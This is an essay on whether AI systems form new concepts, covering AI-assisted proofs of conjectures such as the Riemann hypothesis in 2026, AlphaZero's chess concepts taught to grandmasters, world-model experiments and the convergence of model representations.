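In mathematics, a correct proof settles the question and a computer can check it, so there is no problem of rival theories fitting the same data. In 2026, AI systems proved or disproved several famous conjectures. These results are the best cases so far for examining whether a machine has found a new concept or combined existing human concepts.

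### Proofs that experts have followed

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a nineteenth-century formula estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, and the formula is off by only about 17 billion. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of this error to the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers where it equals zero. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that affect the error have real part 1/2, which implies that the error never grows much faster than √*x*.

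The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, requiring only that the real parts stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. OpenAI published an AI proof of it on 6 October 2026, and number theorists have since worked through it, including Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques it uses. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the AI found hidden connections between old ones. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It is a new result in existing concepts, the second of the five grades. It also shows that experts can be wrong about which problems need new concepts, even after more than a century of work.

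The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture belongs in the same grade. The startup Physical Superintelligence produced it in November with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. If a quantum computer looks up its input *T* times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture is that whenever such a polynomial varies appreciably between inputs, at least one bit has an appreciable influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, work out what remains of the polynomial, and repeat until little variation is left. This lets it approximate the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without exponentially more lookups. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

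Mathematicians had also worked out much of the approach behind this year's results on fluids. In September Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster showed that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time under several equations with a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) described this as carrying through an approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, in which small, rapidly varying corrections grow by drawing on the existing flow. In November they and their AI tools removed the need for an outside force in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction. They built an approximate solution on a computer and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls this method one of the expected paths to the result.

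Two other cases are harder to grade. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture of 1991. Waves focus less when averaged over a period of time than they can at a single moment, and the conjecture gives a precise limit on that average. The proof also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. Both conjectures use established concepts, so the proof is at least a new result. It would also contain a learnable concept if mathematicians could use a new idea from it to solve other problems.

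On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that does not. Per Enflo had already built such operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces, so this kind of object was familiar. The paper is five pages long, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026). Its argument was very hard to find, but specialists should be able to study it in full.

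### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a complete check of all 175,187 files and a further check by a second, independently written program. Both programs accepted the proof. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need about 197 days to read it.

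People have begun to work out how it goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

1. Tools from number theory give an upper limit for certain sums over primes. The limit holds throughout ranges that start as far out as one likes.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push the sums above that limit, so there are none.
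3. The zeros that matter come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses chains of theta lifts, an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chains are very long, with about √*x* lifts for primes up to *x*, or 1,000 lifts when *x* is a million. Alpöge credits Claude with making them that long. He also says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who dealt with a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis in the 1960s.

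Tao writes that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So the proof seems to combine known parts in a new way. Alpöge also contributed some of that arrangement. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

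Nobody yet understands the whole proof. Alpöge says he has not mastered all the mathematics around it, and experts could not make sense of the outline he published. Maksym Radziwiłł complains that mathematics is about asking "why?" and the proof doesn't answer that (reported in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it.

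That seems to conflate having a proof with understanding it. The Lean check gives excellent reason to believe the hypothesis is true, whatever we call the 17 million lines. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) puts it better: a proof used to exist only alongside its author's understanding, and now the two are separate. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book and taken it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it. A commenter on the post pointed out that no single person understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either. But people wrote every part of that proof, so somebody had understood each part.

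For now the Riemann proof counts as a new result. People can't check it without a computer, but a result is aid-bound only if people fail without the aid even after long training, and they have had only a few weeks. They are already making progress toward understanding it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he is writing with AI help, grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day, though it still leaves thirteen steps unproved. A shortened version of the Lean proof appeared within five days of the original. If Deutsch is right that people can follow any explanation, they will succeed. Aaronson also thinks they will, but expects it to take years. The real test will be whether mathematicians can then answer new questions, such as which other functions the argument works for and where it would break down.

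On 7 December Alpöge announced a much longer list of results in number theory, including the abc conjecture, and this time he credited a new concept. *The Singularity* (Woit, 2026) quotes him as saying that the key was finding "the right definition", and that it felt like "finally being able to meet the integers for the first time". If other mathematicians learn the definition and use it on their own problems, it will be the clearest example of a learnable concept that an AI system has helped to produce. However, the announcement did not include the definition. *C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres* (Lausson, 2026) counted 41 published files, none of which contained a proof. The mathematician Yiannis Sakellaridis guessed in a comment on Woit's post that the definition extends an existing concept, the shtuka, to a setting where nobody had managed to define it. If so, the definition would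 still be new, but people would already have developed most of the idea.

### Publishing without understanding

AI has also made it possible for authors to publish correct work that they don't understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because, as its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The experimental rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the list for 2027 had 1,665 by November.

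Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, asks contributors to state how much of their paper they understand, according to Quanta Magazine. Both measures separate an author's understanding from the correctness of the proof. A video is a fairly weak check because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI had written. Questions from a live audience would be harder to prepare for.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

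In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn what AlphaZero had found. To find concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with one that it evaluated and rejected. They treated any pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen lines as a candidate concept, whether or not anyone had a name for it.

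They then filtered the candidate concepts by teachability and novelty. They tested teachability by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checking whether it made the stronger version's moves in other positions. They tested novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games.

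The four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, then studied similar puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried unseen puzzles. Their scores rose by about 6 to 42 percentage points. But each of them attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles before the lesson and the same number after it, so the smallest gain was a single extra puzzle. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles for the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle, or from trying harder to think like a computer.

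This is still the best example of a learnable concept from a machine, because the grandmasters applied what they had learned without AlphaZero's help. It doesn't fully meet the standard for that grade, which also requires people to explain the concept. The grandmasters learned from examples and could have picked up a useful habit without knowing why it works. The filter for teachable concepts also favoured ones that people could learn.

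### Predicting orbits and rediscovering physics

AlphaZero's games could give people new ideas about chess partly because its moves were better than theirs. But a system can predict accurately without gaining new ideas. A network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary positions forecast orbits almost perfectly but had not learned Newton's force law. On the five-grade scale, its forecasts are at most faster use, because astronomers could already do the same calculations.

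Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests why the network fell short. They trained networks on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The networks became good at predicting legal moves, but they tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. This is enough to predict the next move but not to keep track of the game. The orbit network may similarly have learned only the distinctions it needed to continue a curve. The researchers also gave language models from 2025 a set of planetary positions, with the correct forces for some of them, and asked for the remaining forces. The answers didn't follow Newton's law, although it must have appeared many times in the models' training data.

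A language model that explains relativity may only be repeating its training data, so several people have trained models only on old texts. A model trained on nothing written after 1904 that still arrived at special relativity would have formed the concept itself. In 2026 the developer Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of famous experiments from the following years. Some of its answers described light as coming in definite quantities of energy, which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. Hla considered the model too small to reason properly.

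An answer like that is weak evidence. Whoever chooses the experiments knows which ones turned out to matter, and picking them out was a large part of the original discovery. The model might also produce many other answers that nobody would quote. Giving the model all the data of the time, as *The Industrialization of Research* proposes, would be a stronger test, especially if it then used its idea to make correct predictions.

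Failure would be hard to interpret too, because there is so little old text. Ranke-4B, a family of historical language models whose earliest version uses text only up to 1913, was trained on about 80 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. A historical model that failed to find relativity might just be too weak. Its training texts may also leak later knowledge, for example through a modern introduction to a reprinted book, which would make a success look better than it was.

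Even a clear success would show only that a machine can form a concept that physicists also later formed. That would be important evidence about machines, but it would not show a limit on human understanding, because students learn special relativity in a term.

### Whether different models converge on one picture

If networks built in different ways all came to represent the world similarly, this might suggest that they had found something in the world itself. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made this case in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that pictures and texts are both products of the same underlying events, so models trained on either should come to represent which events tend to occur together. Their representations should become more alike as the models improve.

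Huh and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. The score is the average proportion of matches. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models generally scored higher, with a maximum of about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. The researchers said they did not know whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

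*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) supports the idea for models trained on text. Jha and colleagues translated one model's representations of sentences into another's without any examples of matching pairs, by lining up the overall shapes of two separate collections of representations. This would hardly be possible if the two models had organised language in unrelated ways.

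Later tests of the broader hypothesis have been less favourable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, whose work Pierucci and colleagues summarise, corrected the usual measures of similarity for the size of the models. This made the evidence for overall convergence much weaker, though models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian view. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement about neighbours also fell substantially when theollection contained millions of items instead of about 1,000. In a small collection, a spaniel's nearest neighbour may be the only other dog, so two models can agree by recognising dogs. When there are thousands of spaniels, the models have to agree about which one is most similar.

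Models seem to share broad categories more than fine detail. People already have those categories, so this is poor evidence of a deeper view of reality than ours. The models also learned from similar human data, so their agreement may partly reflect that data. Agreement between models trained on data from different instruments, without human labels, would be better evidence about the world.

### Looking for concepts without human counterparts

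Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could also converge on a distinction that people have no concept for and could not describe. They call such distinctions xeno-representations.

Their argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions has to change for a real computer, which has only finitely many internal states. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to divide these states into two groups. Somebody could describe any of these divisions by listing the states in one group. For a large network, the list would be finite but far too long to use. For real machines, the argument therefore supports aid-bound concepts more than closed ones.

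Researchers may be able to locate a pattern in an AI system and measure its effects without knowing what it means. Before counting it as a likely xeno-representation, Pierucci and colleagues also check that the pattern stays the same while attempts to interpret it give weak or shifting answers. The result depends on how well people can currently describe such patterns, so a better description could lead researchers to reclassify a xeno-representation as a familiar concept.

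Inside AI models, researchers have mostly found concepts that people already have, such as refusal, truth and sentiment. Pierucci and colleagues compare the scarcity of unfamiliar concepts to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. They attribute it to the fact that many of the methods involve starting with a human concept and looking for it inside the model. Even when researchers don't start with a concept, they usually count a pattern as a success when someone can give it a sensible label.

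The mathematical results were selected in a similar way, because people posed the problems in concepts they already had. Lean also requires every new term to be explicitly defined using terms that trace back to ones people have defined. A Lean proof can therefore be too long to understand, but people can look up every term in it. A machine might use a concept that humans can't understand to find a proof, and leave no trace of that concept in the written steps.

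Most of these systems also learned from human writing, which makes them likely to represent the world in human terms. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess, but people invented those too. Models trained on other kinds of data may be more likely to show new understanding. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which record how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and touch sensors that turn pressure into detailed images of a deformed surface. A model could learn to make reliable distinctions in such data that no person has perceived or named.
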